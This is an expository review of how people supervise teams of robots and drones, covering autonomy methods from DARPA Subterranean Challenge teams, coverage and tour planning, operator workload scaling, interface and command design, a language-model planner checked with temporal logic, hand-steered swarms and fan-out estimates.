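While the operator studies an image, the four drones have to stay airborne, keep apart, choose where to go next and detect when something has gone wrong. The software for this draws on four disciplines. Robotics supplies the sensing and mapping that a robot uses to locate itself. Control theory describes motion with equations and proves how a machine will behave under stated assumptions. Operations research defines a quantity to minimise, such as total flying time, and searches for the plan that minimises it within the constraints. Machine learning fits a model to examples, for instance to recognise a person in a camera image or to move a robot arm. A proof holds in every case that meets its assumptions, so field tests are especially useful for finding which assumptions fail.

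### Moving without a pilot

*A Survey of Research on Control of Teams of Small Robots* (Young and Kott, 2016) describes two basic ways to organise a robot's decisions. A hierarchical robot senses its surroundings, updates a model of them, plans and then acts. A reactive robot links what it senses directly to an action and mostly skips the modelling and planning. Most multi-robot designs combine the two.

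Team MARBLE, a group based at the University of Colorado Boulder, entered DARPA's Subterranean Challenge, in which robots search tunnels, underground urban spaces and caves for objects. Ohradzansky, Rush and colleagues (2021) report in *Multi-Agent Autonomy* that the team's planner produced sensible routes around large obstacles but took no account of smaller rocks or raised sections of concrete. A robot following such a route could get stuck, so the team added a reactive controller, which measures the ground just ahead and steers around a hazard or stops.

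A robot also has to know where it is, and GPS does not work underground. The team first tried software that tracks position from camera images and motion sensors. It worked in the laboratory, but in a field exercise it lost track because of reflections, poor light and featureless surfaces, and sometimes could not recover. The team switched to laser scanning.

### Dividing tasks and territory

A team must also decide which robot does what. For a small squad of robots guarding a building, Young and Kott suggest a chief robot that takes the mission from a soldier, splits it into tasks such as patrolling the second floor, and revises the plan as reports arrive. This requires radio contact with the chief.

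MARBLE's robots often lost contact, so they used a form of auction with no auctioneer. Each robot listed places it could explore, from the shortest path to the longest, and announced the first. If another robot had announced a place close to that one and had a shorter path, the first robot moved down its list. No robot waited for a reply, so the worst result of a lost message was usually that two robots explored the same place.

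In simulation, the auction was highly effective at keeping robots from exploring the same areas. At the competitions, the team deployed too few robots to see much of this effect, and sharing maps helped more. At the starting gate, the second robot could plan a route down a whole hallway because the first had already mapped it. But shared maps also spread errors. At one event, a misaligned map from the first robot placed a wall across the second robot's hallway. The second robot could still get through because the software gave priority to each robot's own measurements.

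Auctions suit missions with separate goals. When robots must watch a whole area indefinitely, a common alternative is to give each robot its own territory. *Asynchronous and Dynamic Coverage Control Scheme for Persistent Surveillance Missions* (Peters, Wang and colleagues, 2016) presents one such method, which also appears in Peters's dissertation. The robots contact a base station one at a time, on no fixed schedule, and never communicate with each other.

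This makes it hard to move a boundary. Suppose a block of ground should pass from drone A to drone B. If A gives it up first, neither drone covers the block until B calls in. If B takes it first, both drones have it and they could collide. The method allows a temporary gap to rule out the collision. The base station assigns the block to B when B calls in, but B must stay out until a timer expires. The timer allows for the latest moment A can next call in, plus the time A needs to leave.

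The base station chooses boundaries by minimising the expected time to reach an event:

H = Σₖ (travel time to cell k from its robot's reference point) × (probability that the event is in cell k)

It redraws a territory only if doing so lowers H. Peters and colleagues prove that if the probabilities stay constant, the territories stop changing after a finite time. After that, neither moving the reference points alone nor redrawing the boundaries alone would lower H, though changing both together still might.

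They also prove a limit on how long any cell can go uncovered. A cell counts as covered when some robot may enter it, even if no robot has looked at it recently. In a simulation, four robots shared a square of 400 cells that took 100 time units to cross at full speed, and each robot contacted the base at least every 10 units. The proven limit was 770 units. In 50 runs, the longest gap was 186 units, and most runs had no gap longer than 75.

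The guarantee against collisions also depends on a known maximum time between a robot's contacts with the base. If a robot gets stuck out of radio range, this assumption fails, and another robot might enter ground that the first still occupies.

### A repeating tour for a drone that cannot stop

Once a drone has its own set of sites, it needs a route. A fixed-wing drone cannot hover over a site or turn on the spot, so planning its route is harder than finding the shortest line through points on a map. *UAV Surveillance Under Visibility and Dwell-Time Constraints* (Peters, Surana et al., 2019) addresses the dissertation's version of this problem for a single drone. It models the drone as a Dubins vehicle, which moves forward at constant speed and cannot turn more tightly than a fixed radius.

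In the main example, the drone flies at 39 metres per second at a height of 1,000 metres. Its minimum turning radius is 750 metres, so its tightest circle is about 4.7 km long and takes two minutes. Each of the five targets has a range of acceptable camera angles and a required number of loops, which sets the dwell time. Some also have a required viewing direction. One target needs three full circles with the camera tilted between 22.5 and 67.5 degrees below the horizontal, so at this height the drone must stay between about 410 and 2,410 metres from the target along the ground.

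The method turns this into a problem that a computer can search:

1. For each target, the software picks a set of starting points inside the permitted zone. Each has a position and a heading, and each belongs to a particular loop that begins and ends there.
2. It computes the shortest flyable path between every pair of starting points.
3. It gives each connection a cost, the time for the loop at the first point plus the flight to the next.
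4. It looks for the cheapest closed tour that uses exactly one starting point per target.

The last step is a generalised travelling salesperson problem. With 50 starting points for each of five targets, there would already be 7.5 billion possible tours, so Peters and colleagues use a solver that finds good tours quickly without guaranteeing the best one. In symbols, the problem is:

minimise Σₖ (loop time at target k + flight time from target k to the next), subject to (time to reach the first target) ≤ ε

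The sum includes the flight from the last target back to the first, so the drone can repeat the tour. The mission planner chooses ε, the longest acceptable wait before the drone reaches its first target.

A simpler planner that always flies to the nearest permitted starting point tends to arrive at the outer edge of a zone and circle there. For the target that needs three circles, circling would take about 19 minutes at the outer edge, compared with six on the tightest circle. Peters and colleagues found that the simpler planner could perform arbitrarily badly as the number of loops increased.

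Only the limit ε represents a need of the people using the images. Mission planning often cannot continue until some imagery arrives, so they may want images of the first target early even if the whole tour takes longer. In a two-target example, the best tour takes 849 seconds if the drone has at least 25 seconds to reach its first target. Cutting that limit to about 16 seconds lengthens every lap to 881 seconds.

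The optimisation leaves out the rest of the operator's work. The number of loops is fixed before take-off, when nobody knows how long an image will take to judge. The drone completes its two-minute circle even if the operator is sure after 20 seconds, and then leaves even if the operator is still unsure. The optimisation also does not consider whether the operator is free when the drone arrives. A shorter tour delivers images more often, which can put an operator who is already behind further behind. Peters and colleagues leave uncertain dwell times and the operator's analysis of images to future work, and the joint methods in *Coordination Strategies for Human Supervisory Control of Robotic Teams* include the operator's task load.

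### How the operator's effort grows with the team

The amount of work that better autonomy saves the operator varies with how the robots in the team relate to each other. Michael Lewis and co-workers classified tasks by how quickly the operator's effort grows as robots are added, borrowing the notation computer scientists use for the running time of programs. In *Human Teams for Large Scale Multirobot Control*, Lee, Chien and colleagues (2009) match a human role to each class.

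| What the operator commands | Effort for n robots | Role |
|---|---|---|
| The whole group, with one command | Roughly constant, O(1) | Commander |
| Independent robots, one by one | Proportional to n, O(n) | Operator |
| Robots whose actions depend on each other | Faster than proportional, O(>n) | Coordinator |

"Operator" has a narrower meaning in this table than elsewhere, since one supervisor may fill all three roles in the same mission.

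*Enabling Human Interaction with Bio-Inspired Robot Teams* gives a fixed formation as an example of constant effort, since the operator steers one robot and the others follow. Directing four drones that each need a new destination every few minutes takes proportional effort. For the third class, *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) repeats Lewis's example of two robots pushing a box by its corners, where the operator has to switch back and forth between them to keep the box straight. In the worst case, every robot affects every other, so tripling a team from four robots to twelve raises the number of possible conflicts between pairs from six to 66.

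The class depends on the software as well as the task. MARBLE's robots use an auction to avoid choosing the same tunnel while the radio works. Without the auction, the supervisor would have to do that coordination.

The same number of robots can therefore be easy or hard to direct. In experiments that Lee and colleagues describe, people who set waypoints for search-and-rescue robots were at or over their limits with 12. Taranta and colleagues report that one user controlled 174 vehicles, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground, in the final field experiment of DARPA's OFFSET programme in November 2021. That user assigned tactics to groups of vehicles, and the software broke each tactic down into actions for individual robots. The two figures measure different things, because the number of vehicles under command does not show how well the user could follow or correct them.

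*Human Interaction with Robot Swarms* (Kolling, Walker and colleagues, 2015) describes swarms as large numbers of robots that collaborate autonomously. Each robot typically follows simple rules based on its neighbours, such as keeping close without colliding, and together these rules produce the group's movement. Adding a robot requires little reconfiguration. But the operator has less direct control over any one robot, and the timing of a command can matter in an unexpected way.

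Designers usually assume that an independent robot performs worse the longer the operator ignores it, which is the idea behind neglect time. Sycara (2016), in *Robust Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms*, gives cases where waiting helps. In one simulation, the operator sent a swarm towards a new goal as soon as the goal appeared, but the swarm split and only four robots arrived. All of them arrived when the operator gave the same command later. A swarm that needs few commands may therefore still be difficult to command well. Sycara and co-workers call this benefit of waiting "neglect benevolence" and have proved that it occurs in all stable linear time-invariant systems, a standard class of models in control theory.

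Also, only the effort of giving commands stays constant. Someone still has to judge a formation's images, even if it needs few orders. Sycara notes that making use of the information accounted for 77% of human effort in operations with Predator drones.

### Where autonomy ran out

Finally, an unattended team must notice its own failures. MARBLE's robots could do this in simple cases. If a robot could not reach a goal, its software marked the area so that the planner would stop sending it there. A robot can detect this kind of failure by comparing its position with the goal.

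In the Tunnel event, the team used an earlier planner that represented the mine as a network of junctions and passages. When a robot failed to get through a passage, the planner could leave it marked as unexplored and choose it again. Robots wasted exploration time this way on several occasions. The team's later remedy was to keep a list of recent attempts.

Robots could not detect other failures because they had nothing to compare their data with. MARBLE scored 17 objects in the Tunnel event, but its robots had originally reported eight of them in the wrong place because of an error in aligning their maps with the organisers' coordinates at the starting gate. Even if a robot recognised an object and placed it correctly on its own map, the reported position would be wrong. The human supervisor noticed the pattern and corrected the positions before submitting the reports.

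The team had planned for very little human input because the rules allowed only one supervisor and the robots had to work beyond radio range. After field deployments, the team gave the supervisor ways to correct reports, set a goal by hand and drive a robot with a joystick. Ohradzansky and colleagues still did not want manual control in normal operation, but in some unexpected events it was the only way to recover a robot. Manual goals were also useful when the supervisor saw something worth inspecting. The supervisor's workload rose substantially as the fleet grew, but the team eased it by changing the interface.

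This is one team's account of its own robots, and some of the faults had straightforward fixes, such as better software to remove the planner's loop. But the team probably could not have predicted every such fault. A supervisor with only high-level commands would have had no way to rescue a robot from an unpredicted fault, so a manual fallback seems well worth keeping even when the autonomy is good.

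### Robots that learn from human takeovers

In the systems above, an intervention solves one problem and leaves the robot's software unchanged. With a learned robot policy, developers can use the intervention as training data. The policy is a neural network that turns sensor readings into movements, and a vision-language-action model is a policy that takes camera images and a written instruction. Such a policy can handle tasks that are hard to program by hand, but it lacks the kind of proof that Peters and colleagues give for their territories. Developers have to find many of its weaknesses by watching it fail.

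*HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, Shanghai AI Laboratory, July 2026) describes a system with twelve robots and two people. The robots handle laboratory equipment, for example by moving test tubes between racks.

The Floor Operator walks among the robots, watches for trouble and resets the objects after each attempt, often arranging them in ways that have caused failures before. The Teleoperator stays in one place with a virtual-reality headset and takes control of one robot at a time. Good teleoperation takes weeks or months to learn, so dividing the work this way keeps the Teleoperator from spending time on walking and resetting.

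A takeover starts when the Floor Operator presses a key on a portable keyboard or when a second neural network predicts from the camera images that the robot needs help. The robot then discards its queued movements and waits in standby. The system sends the robot's camera feed to the Teleoperator, who takes control once the headset's signals reach the robot. If two robots need help at the same time, one presumably has to wait.

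Zhai and colleagues trained the predictor on the Floor Operator's decisions, using moments when the Floor Operator pressed the key as examples of needing help and moments from normal operation as examples of not needing it. The predictor can therefore take over some of the monitoring, but it probably misses the kinds of trouble that the Floor Operator tends to miss.

After each round of attempts, the policy trains on the Teleoperator's corrections and on recordings of the robots working alone. Another model first cuts each recording into segments, keeping those that show progress or recovery and discarding idle time and mistakes. If a robot dropped a tube, picked it up and finished the task, training on the whole recording would also teach the policy to drop tubes.

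The table shows the results after two rounds of training, or one round for the stirrer task. The last column shows the results when the final round used the same starting policy and the same number of human corrections, but no recordings of the robots working alone.

| Task | Success before | Success after | Completed per hour, before and after | Success with corrections only in final round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
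| Put a beaker in a refrigerator | 20% | 80% | 10 → 42 | 60% |
| Load a microplate reader | 30% | 90% | 13 → 42 | 60% |
| Move four test tubes | 35% | 95% | 14 → 37 | 70% |
| Set up a magnetic stirrer | 55% | 90% | 66 → 112 | 70% |

In the three tasks with two rounds, the first round made the robots more successful but slower, because they had learned to recover from mistakes but still made many. The second round made them faster again. An average attempt at the refrigerator task took 72 seconds at the start, 85 after the first round and 67 after the second.

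In all seven comparisons, adding the edited recordings to the corrections raised the success rate 1.5 to 3 times as much as corrections alone did. This supports using the robots' own recordings, but it does not show how much of the benefit came from editing them and how much from having more data. The differences may also be imprecise. Every success rate is a multiple of 5%, which is consistent with 20 attempts per condition. If that was the number, the refrigerator result of 80% versus 60% is a difference of four attempts.

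The human effort was still considerable, with 652 corrections over the two rounds of the test-tube task. Zhai and colleagues define human efficiency as improvement per unit of human labour and time, but they compare improvement per correction, which leaves out the hours the Floor Operator spent watching and resetting.

They also did not test the division of roles against an alternative, such as giving each person six robots, since both conditions used the same two people and twelve robots. Lee and colleagues compared two ways of organising a pair of people in a search task with 24 robots. Pairs in which each person had 12 robots searched a somewhat larger area than pairs who shared all 24, but they did not find more victims. In both arrangements the two people did the same kind of work, so the experiment does not show whether specialised roles like those in HELP are worthwhile.

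## The interface: how information and commands pass between operator and robots

In the HELP laboratory, the Floor Operator can walk up to a robot and look at it, but the distant operator of the four drones depends entirely on screens and controls. That operator cannot know about a cracked propeller unless a sensor reports it, and cannot get the drones to make a lower pass over a site unless the interface has a control for requesting one.

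Three disciplines contribute to the design of these interfaces. Researchers in human-computer interaction build prototypes, watch people use them, and compare errors, completion times and ratings. Cognitive engineers usually start earlier, by working out which decisions a job requires and what a person needs to know for each. Display designers look for colours, shapes and positions that let people read a value at a glance. Much of the evidence comes from comparing a new interface with an older or simpler one, so the results depend heavily on which interface is used for comparison.

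### What each channel loses

An interface carries status up to the operator and commands down to the robots. Both channels lose information, partly by design. *Copiloting Autonomous Multi-Robot Missions* (Kaufmann, Trybula and colleagues, 2022) describes the interface that Team CoSTAR, led by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, used in the final of DARPA's Subterranean Challenge. Each robot produced more than 30 sensor and status readings, so a team of six produced over 180. The designers had to choose which to keep in view, combine or hide.

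Miller (2014), in *Delegation and transparency*, argues that automation cannot save operators any mental effort if they must know everything it is doing and why. He proposes that the delegated task should determine what the software reports. For example, an operator who has delegated only the route to site 7 needs to know if the drone cannot get there, but not its motor temperatures.

Status information can also be wrong or late. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex environments*, where image-recognition software labelled a disinfectant as a fire extinguisher until an expert corrected it. Delay is harder to notice. If the map is five seconds out of date, a drone flying at 39 metres per second is almost 200 metres from its displayed position.

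Commands sent to a robot usually omit the operator's reason for giving them. For example, an operator who wants to know whether anyone is in a storage yard might send a drone to a point above it. If fog covers the yard, the drone cannot infer that a view from the neighbouring street would do. The operator can also select the wrong drone or send a command based on an outdated map position.

### Five ways to give a command

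Suppose the yard is site 7 and has a tall mast beside it. The operator could ask for new images in several ways.

| Command | What the operator specifies | What the software fills in | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waypoints | Each point on one drone's route | Steering between the points | The operator overlooks the mast, or neglects the other three drones |
| Goal | "Drone 2, photograph site 7" | The route and camera angle | The drone takes a route the operator would have rejected |
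| Play | "Inspect site 7", perhaps with a time limit | Which drones go and what each one does | The play does not suit the situation |
| Group-level steering | An area, direction or spacing for all four | Each drone's position | One drone gets stuck behind the mast while the others move on |
| Natural language | "Check the yard again before dark" | Which yard, how many images and by when | The software makes a sensible plan for the wrong yard |

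Waypoints take the most effort to specify and leave the least to interpretation. Natural language differs from the other four because it is a way of expressing a command, and the command can be precise or vague. An operator could dictate exact waypoints aloud, for example. The risk is that a request can sound complete while leaving out necessary details.

A play is a named, pre-planned group behaviour that the operator can call up and adjust, like a play in a sports team's playbook. *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation* (Miller, 2005) describes a play called "Overfly target" for the Playbook interface. It includes getting an aircraft airborne, flying it to the target and photographing the target. The flight is further divided into a series of waypoints. The operator can call the whole play and let the software plan the details, command only the flight, or set the waypoints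 one by one.

Miller separates three dimensions of delegation. Abstraction is how broad the delegated task is, aggregation is how many resources come with it, and authority is how far the subordinate may go without the supervisor's approval. A system becomes more automated when any of them increases. Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale mainly measures authority, so "fly to this waypoint" and "inspect the whole district" get the same rating if both need one click of approval.

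Authority can also vary within a play. The operator could let the software choose the route to site 7 but require approval before any drone takes off. An operator who worries about one step therefore does not have to go back to setting waypoints for every step.

Software can also help the operator form the command. Chen and colleagues' Army review describes a study by Stubbs and co-workers in which a simulated "robot proxy" helped operators plan and also supervised less autonomous exploration robots. Operators with the proxy understood the robots' abilities more accurately and explored more efficiently.

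### The RoboFlag experiments

Early evidence for plays comes from RoboFlag, a simulated game of capture the flag. In *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision*, Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues (2005) had participants supervise up to eight robots against an opponent with the same number. Participants commanded their robots through a simple version of Playbook, using plays, manual waypoints or both.

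In the first experiment, where the opponent was unpredictably offensive or defensive, the delegation interface raised the mission success rate and shortened the missions. In the second, participants performed best when they could use both plays and waypoints, although they rated their workload slightly higher. This makes sense if operators use plays in ordinary situations and waypoints to redirect a robot when a play does not fit.

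The third experiment compared eight interfaces that differed in how abstract a command could be and in whether participants could assign a play to one robot or to several. Flexible interfaces led to better performance than restricted ones with four robots, but not with eight. Parasuraman and colleagues also simulated the operator's sequence of tasks many times with random variation, and the simulated changes in workload closely matched those of the participants.

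The result for eight robots is awkward because delegation is supposed to make larger teams manageable. One possible explanation is that flexibility adds work. The operator has to choose the type of command and the number of robots before each command, and has less time to choose with eight robots. If so, a sensible design would offer one default command and keep the alternatives easily available. The experiments also used plays that the designers had written for this game, so they provide little evidence about plays that almost fit, which an operator might keep using for convenience.

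### One robot or the whole team

The simplest status display gives every robot its own icon and readings, but nobody could read every icon with 174 vehicles, as in the OFFSET exercise. An aggregate display combines the icons and readings. Chen and colleagues reproduce a design by Humphrey and co-workers that can draw a team as individual robots, a semitransparent shape or a solid one. Kaufmann and colleagues cite research by Roundtree and co-workers which found that displays of collective status could improve performance, but add that the right design depends on the task, the team's size and the mission's goals.

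An aggregate is often enough for deciding where to send the group next, but it is much less useful for diagnosing a fault because it hides the differences between robots. Suppose the four drones have battery levels of 70%, 68%, 71% and 23%. The average is 58%, which looks healthy. Displaying the lowest value would reveal a problem, but not which drone has it or why. The battery may be old, the drone may be flying into a headwind, or the sensor may be wrong. The operator needs that drone's recent history to decide whether to recall it, change its route or ignore the reading.

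Even a good display can omit information the operator needs to handle an unusual fault. In the Subterranean Challenge final, CoSTAR's supervisor went back to RViz, an older program for viewing robot data, to see the robots' cost maps, which represent the risks each robot perceives around it. The interface the team had built to replace RViz did not include these maps. Its designers had prepared for normal operation, when operators do not need them.

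Diagnosis can also require comparing robots. The MARBLE supervisor corrected the misplaced objects after noticing a pattern in the reports. It therefore seems best for the interface to show the whole group first and keep each robot's details easy to reach. In CoSTAR's interface, one click on a robot's card moved the map to that robot, and another shortcut returned to the overview.

Alerts can direct the operator from one view to the other. CoSTAR's status indicator flashed red when a robot had fallen over, was low on battery or needed assistance. If a robot had several problems, the indicator prioritized the most critical one. This keeps the display readable, but a battery warning could hide a camera failure.

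### What happens next, and what the operator missed

With a map of current positions, the operator has to work out what will happen next. A timeline shows when each drone will reach its next site, so the operator can see, for example, that three sets of images will arrive together in four minutes. Chen and colleagues also show a configural display, which combines several values into one shape. In their example, an operator has four aircraft, and three triangles represent the costs of planned operations. The operator can compare shapes faster than columns of numbers, but has to learn what the shapes mean.

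Other displays show the automation's planned actions, as in a design by Furukawa and co-workers that marks them with dotted lines. On the drone map, a dotted line through a no-fly area would let the operator object before the drone got there, but only if the plan stayed unchanged long enough to read. CoSTAR's planner ran about every 1.5 seconds, and a displayed plan that changed that often could be hard to follow.

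Operators who are interrupted can miss changes in what the robots are doing. For example, after two minutes on a difficult image, an operator might return to the map and find drone 3 heading north. The map shows only the present, so the operator can't tell from it when or why the drone turned. Chen and colleagues include a recovery aid by St. John and co-workers that lists recent events as text. For drone 3, it might list a lost radio link, a skipped site and a new route. This should help because people often miss changes on a map even when they are watching it. With many robots, however, the list becomes too long, and the software has to select which events to show.

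### Deriving an interface before the system exists

Designers normally learn what to display by studying people who already do the job, but a new kind of robotic team has no operators to study yet. In *Interface Design for Unmanned Vehicle Supervision through Hybrid Cognitive Task Analysis*, Macbeth, Cummings and colleagues faced this problem with MAVIES, a system in which one operator supervises an unmanned cargo aircraft and two unmanned scout aircraft. The cargo aircraft lands somewhere dangerous to deliver or collect supplies or people. They used hybrid cognitive task analysis, which starts from a written scenario and the mission's goals and has four steps.

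The first step is a task overview. Macbeth and colleagues divided the mission into five phases: assignment, take-off, en route, insertion or extraction, and return. They listed 28 tasks across these phases and marked each as continuous or sequential.

In the second step, they drew a flowchart of the operator's work in each phase. The charts have 91 blocks, including 39 processes, 20 decisions and 14 loops. Some monitoring loops run throughout the mission and can interrupt anything else, for instance when an aircraft runs low on fuel. Each block has a code, so a designer can trace a feature of the final display back to the task that requires it.

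The third step takes the complex decisions and draws a decision ladder for each. A ladder alternates between things the decision-maker does, such as evaluating a route, and what the decision-maker knows as a result. One ladder in MAVIES covers the question of whether the cargo aircraft has a suitable route:

1. The scouts identify possible routes that meet the fixed limits on fuel, weather and landing sites.
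2. The operator ranks softer criteria, such as distance from hostile forces.
3. The operator or the software evaluates each route's safety now, its efficiency and its likely safety later in the flight.
4. The operator or the software orders the routes by how well they meet the criteria.
5. The operator selects and confirms a route, or sends the scouts to look for another.

Traditional ladders do not specify whether a person or a machine does each step. Macbeth and colleagues added a symbol for steps that a person could not reasonably do without software, such as weighing many variables under time pressure. They also noted possible levels of automation beside the steps. When comparing routes, for example, the software could help the operator explore the alternatives (level 2) or recommend one (level 4). The method leaves the choice between these options to the designer.

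In the fourth step, the team wrote 50 awareness requirements, tracing each through perception, comprehension and projection. For route safety, the operator must see hostile forces, weather and obstacles, understand whether they compromise the current route, and predict the effect on the schedule.

The result was a prototype with two screens. One shows a map on which routes and landing sites are blue if safe, red if unsafe and yellow if the software cannot determine which. Panels below the map let the operator compare routes and change the weight of each criterion. The other screen shows video, alerts, aircraft health and a timeline. The yellow category is a good example of what the analysis can achieve, because it shows the operator where the software's assessment is uncertain, which a display with only "safe" and "unsafe" would have hidden.

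Engineers then began designing algorithms to support the display, reversing the usual order. Macbeth and colleagues left to future work the question of whether this order produces a better system. The method also depends on the scenario. For example, if nobody imagines a landing site turning to mud after the scouts approve it, no block in the flowchart will require a soil reading.

### Copilot: revising an interface in the field

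Team CoSTAR developed its interface through repeated use. In the Subterranean Challenge, each team's single supervisor had 30 minutes to set up and 30 to 60 minutes to explore. By the final, CoSTAR's pit crew had shrunk from nine people to four, and nobody was free to read checklists to the supervisor. The team wrote Copilot, a software assistant that planned and tracked the supervisor's tasks.

With the first version, supervisors no longer had to remember each task, but they had to start most tasks and confirm the results in a separate part of the interface. A scrolling timeline put the four most imminent tasks at the top. With more robots, the list grew, and supervisors had to postpone tasks and do them out of order, which the timeline handled badly.

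In the new version, Copilot's tasks appeared as cards beside the robot they concerned. The screen had three columns, with robot health on the left, task cards in the middle and a three-dimensional map on the right. A mission with four robots involved about 60 tasks before and during deployment. Copilot carried out many of them automatically, retried those that failed, and alerted the supervisor if a task kept failing. Supervisors still had to approve sending a robot into the course.

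The team borrowed the map's layout from strategy games such as *Age of Empires*, in which a player switches between the whole battlefield and a single unit. The supervisor could send any robot somewhere, even one outside the current view, by clicking on the trail of safe points the robots had mapped and choosing the robot from a menu.

The supervisor also had to check the robots' reports of objects they had found. Each check used to take about 90 seconds, partly because the supervisor had to switch programs and type coordinates. The team reached its target of 15 seconds by adding larger images, keyboard shortcuts and a marker that the supervisor could drag on the map. The supervisor could then check nearly six times as many reports in the same total time, so the team lowered the confidence that the detection software needed before reporting an object.

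In one preliminary run of the final event, the team sent six robots into the course in 5 minutes and 31 seconds. In the earlier Urban Circuit, without Copilot or the new interface, robots had taken an average of more than 5.5 minutes each. In the other two runs of the final event, only the first three robots kept to the target of one per minute.

The improvement is large, but the comparison does not isolate the interface's effect, because Copilot, the displays, the crew size and the robots had all changed between the events, and the team had gained experience. The supervisor had less to switch between, which probably helped, but nobody measured whether the job felt easier. Kaufmann and colleagues tracked the open program and the mouse position, but left a structured workload assessment to future work. The team tested up to 11 vehicles at once and settled on six, partly because radio bandwidth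 was limited.

### A language model with rules about order

A Copilot task has to be in the software before the mission starts. A language model can propose steps for a situation that nobody entered in advance, but it may put them in the wrong order or call for something the robots cannot do. Chen, Zhu and colleagues use temporal logic to check the order. Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about time, and one of their basic rules has this form:

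□(event observed → ◇ response)

The square means "at every moment" and the diamond means "eventually". If a robot observes a fire, the response to that fire must eventually follow. Software converts the rules into an automaton, a chart of every permitted order of tasks, and searches it for a way to divide the tasks among groups of robots. The language model then breaks each task into steps, using the most similar case from a library of emergency plans. A scheduler assigns the steps to robots and revises the assignments as conditions change.

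The operator can correct the software's detections, discuss a plan with the language model by voice or text, drag tasks to other robots, draw an area to explore or take control of a robot. In one simulated gas fire, the preferred plan needed a metal mesh, but a drone searched for two minutes without finding one, so the system switched to water.

In a simulated chemical plant, one operator supervised 40 robots for 11 minutes. The system handled 41 tasks made up of 155 steps. In a harder test against other planning systems, it completed 96% of tasks, while the best alternative completed 76%.

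Eighteen volunteers, three of them with relevant professional expertise, then planned both with the system and entirely by hand. With the system, non-experts took 48 seconds to plan instead of 101. The average number of interactions, apparently counted per task, fell from 3.49 to 0.79. The paper's abstract reports a 49% drop in physiological stress, but that figure comes from the NASA-TLX questionnaire. The physiological results, from heart rate and skin conductance, correspond to reductions of only about 11%.

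Reducing human interaction can worsen results. When Chen, Zhu and colleagues removed human checking from the system, plan quality fell from 9.8 to 5.9 and the number of completed tasks from 98 to 57. Experts interacted with the system more than non-experts (1.1 against 0.3) and got better plans (9.8 against 9.0), although three experts are too few to support a firm conclusion. Even the large simulation, which the paper presents as needing only sparse input, involved 140 operator inputs, or about one every five seconds.

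The logic's guarantees are also limited, because "eventually" sets no deadline and the rules do not test whether the software has interpreted the scene correctly. In another example, the software classified green smoke as a useful resource until an expert relabelled it as a toxic gas fire. A plan based on the wrong label could still obey every rule about order, so the operator's check on the labels matters as much as the check on the plan.

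The hardware trial used eight robots and three operators in a 16 by 14 metre model plant. The robots completed all eight tasks in ten minutes, with about 16 interventions per operator. The trial tested the software on real machines, but not at the ratio of 40 robots to one person. Chen, Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the system assumes constant communication and robots that can reliably carry out each step, both of which are doubtful in a real disaster. The volunteers' only alternative to language was manual planning, so the study does not show whether language was better than, for example, a menu of plays connected to the same scheduler.

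### Shaping a swarm by hand

A command can also specify how a group should move without naming tasks. *Fluidic Body* (Eguchi, Yoshida and colleagues, 2026) lets a person steer small tabletop robots with one hand, as though the robots were a liquid. A camera tracks the hand, and the hand's outline sets the area the robots should fill. Raising the hand spreads them out. An open hand makes the swarm soft, so it flows around obstacles, and a closed hand makes it hard enough to push objects.

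The controller treats each robot as a particle of fluid and adds up three forces:

change in velocity = fluid force + repulsion between robots + pull towards the hand's area

The fluid force depends on viscosity, which makes neighbouring robots move at similar velocities, and reference density, which sets how closely they pack. In the experiments, the hard setting had 30 times the viscosity and 1.5 times the reference density of the soft one.

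Eguchi and colleagues first tested the controller without a human operator, comparing it with reciprocal velocity obstacles (RVO), a standard method in which each robot avoids collisions individually. Sixteen simulated robots followed fixed waypoints in 50 trials per condition.

| Controller | Successful trials, passing obstacles | Successful trials, moving an object |
|---|---|---|
| RVO | 8 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
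| Soft fluid | 49 of 50 | 18 of 50 |
| Hard fluid | 35 of 50 | 50 of 50 |

Neither fluid setting was best at both tasks, so the benefit depends on a person switching between them. Seventeen people tried this in virtual reality. The fluid controller and RVO did not differ significantly on either of the two simple tasks. The third task was to push an object aside and then bring the swarm through the gap. All 17 participants succeeded with the fluid controller, compared with eight using RVO. With the fluid controller, average workload was also lower (30 out of 100, compared with 63 for RVO), and participants felt more strongly that they were causing the movement. Several said they could think about where the swarm was going instead of watching individual robots.

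The fluid may not account for all of the advantage. Eguchi and colleagues acknowledge that some of it may come from being able to adjust settings at all, since the RVO settings stayed fixed. The two conditions also used the hand differently. With RVO, each robot followed one joint, whereas the fluid robots spread out to fill the hand's outline.

At a public demonstration, 88 visitors who had used physical robots rated the feeling that their hand controlled the swarm 3.8 out of 5 on average. The demonstration included no other controller for comparison. The most common complaint was delay. The radio link limited commands to one every 100 milliseconds, and the two-wheeled robots had to turn before they could move in a new direction.

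Eguchi and colleagues expect that adding robots would increase the user's effort only slightly, because the hand movements are the same for any number of robots, but every evaluation kept the number fixed. The participants also had no other work to do. They watched the whole swarm from above and guided it continuously, which is closer to shared control than to supervision at intervals. An operator who also had to classify images would need the swarm to behave well unguided, which the experiments did not test.

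## How many robots one person can supervise

Fan-out is the number of similar robots that one operator can supervise effectively. Estimates range from one to more than a hundred, mainly because the amount of work an operator does for each robot varies widely between systems. The usual formula therefore starts with the time an operator must spend on a single robot.

### Deriving fan-out from one robot's cycle

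A supervised robot alternates between receiving the operator's attention and running alone. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator needs to understand the robot's situation, decide what it should do and enter the command. Neglect time (NT) is how long the robot can then run alone before its expected performance falls below a set threshold.

While one robot runs alone, the operator can serve others. If every interaction takes the same time, NT/IT interactions fit into one neglect time, and each can go to a different robot. Adding the original robot gives:

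FO = NT/IT + 1

Suppose a drone can fly alone for 60 seconds and each interaction takes 15 seconds. The operator finishes with drone 1 at 15 seconds, then spends 15 seconds on each of drones 2 to 5, finishing at 75 seconds, just as drone 1 needs attention again. Fan-out is therefore 60/15 + 1 = 5. With a sixth drone, the operator would return to every drone 15 seconds late.

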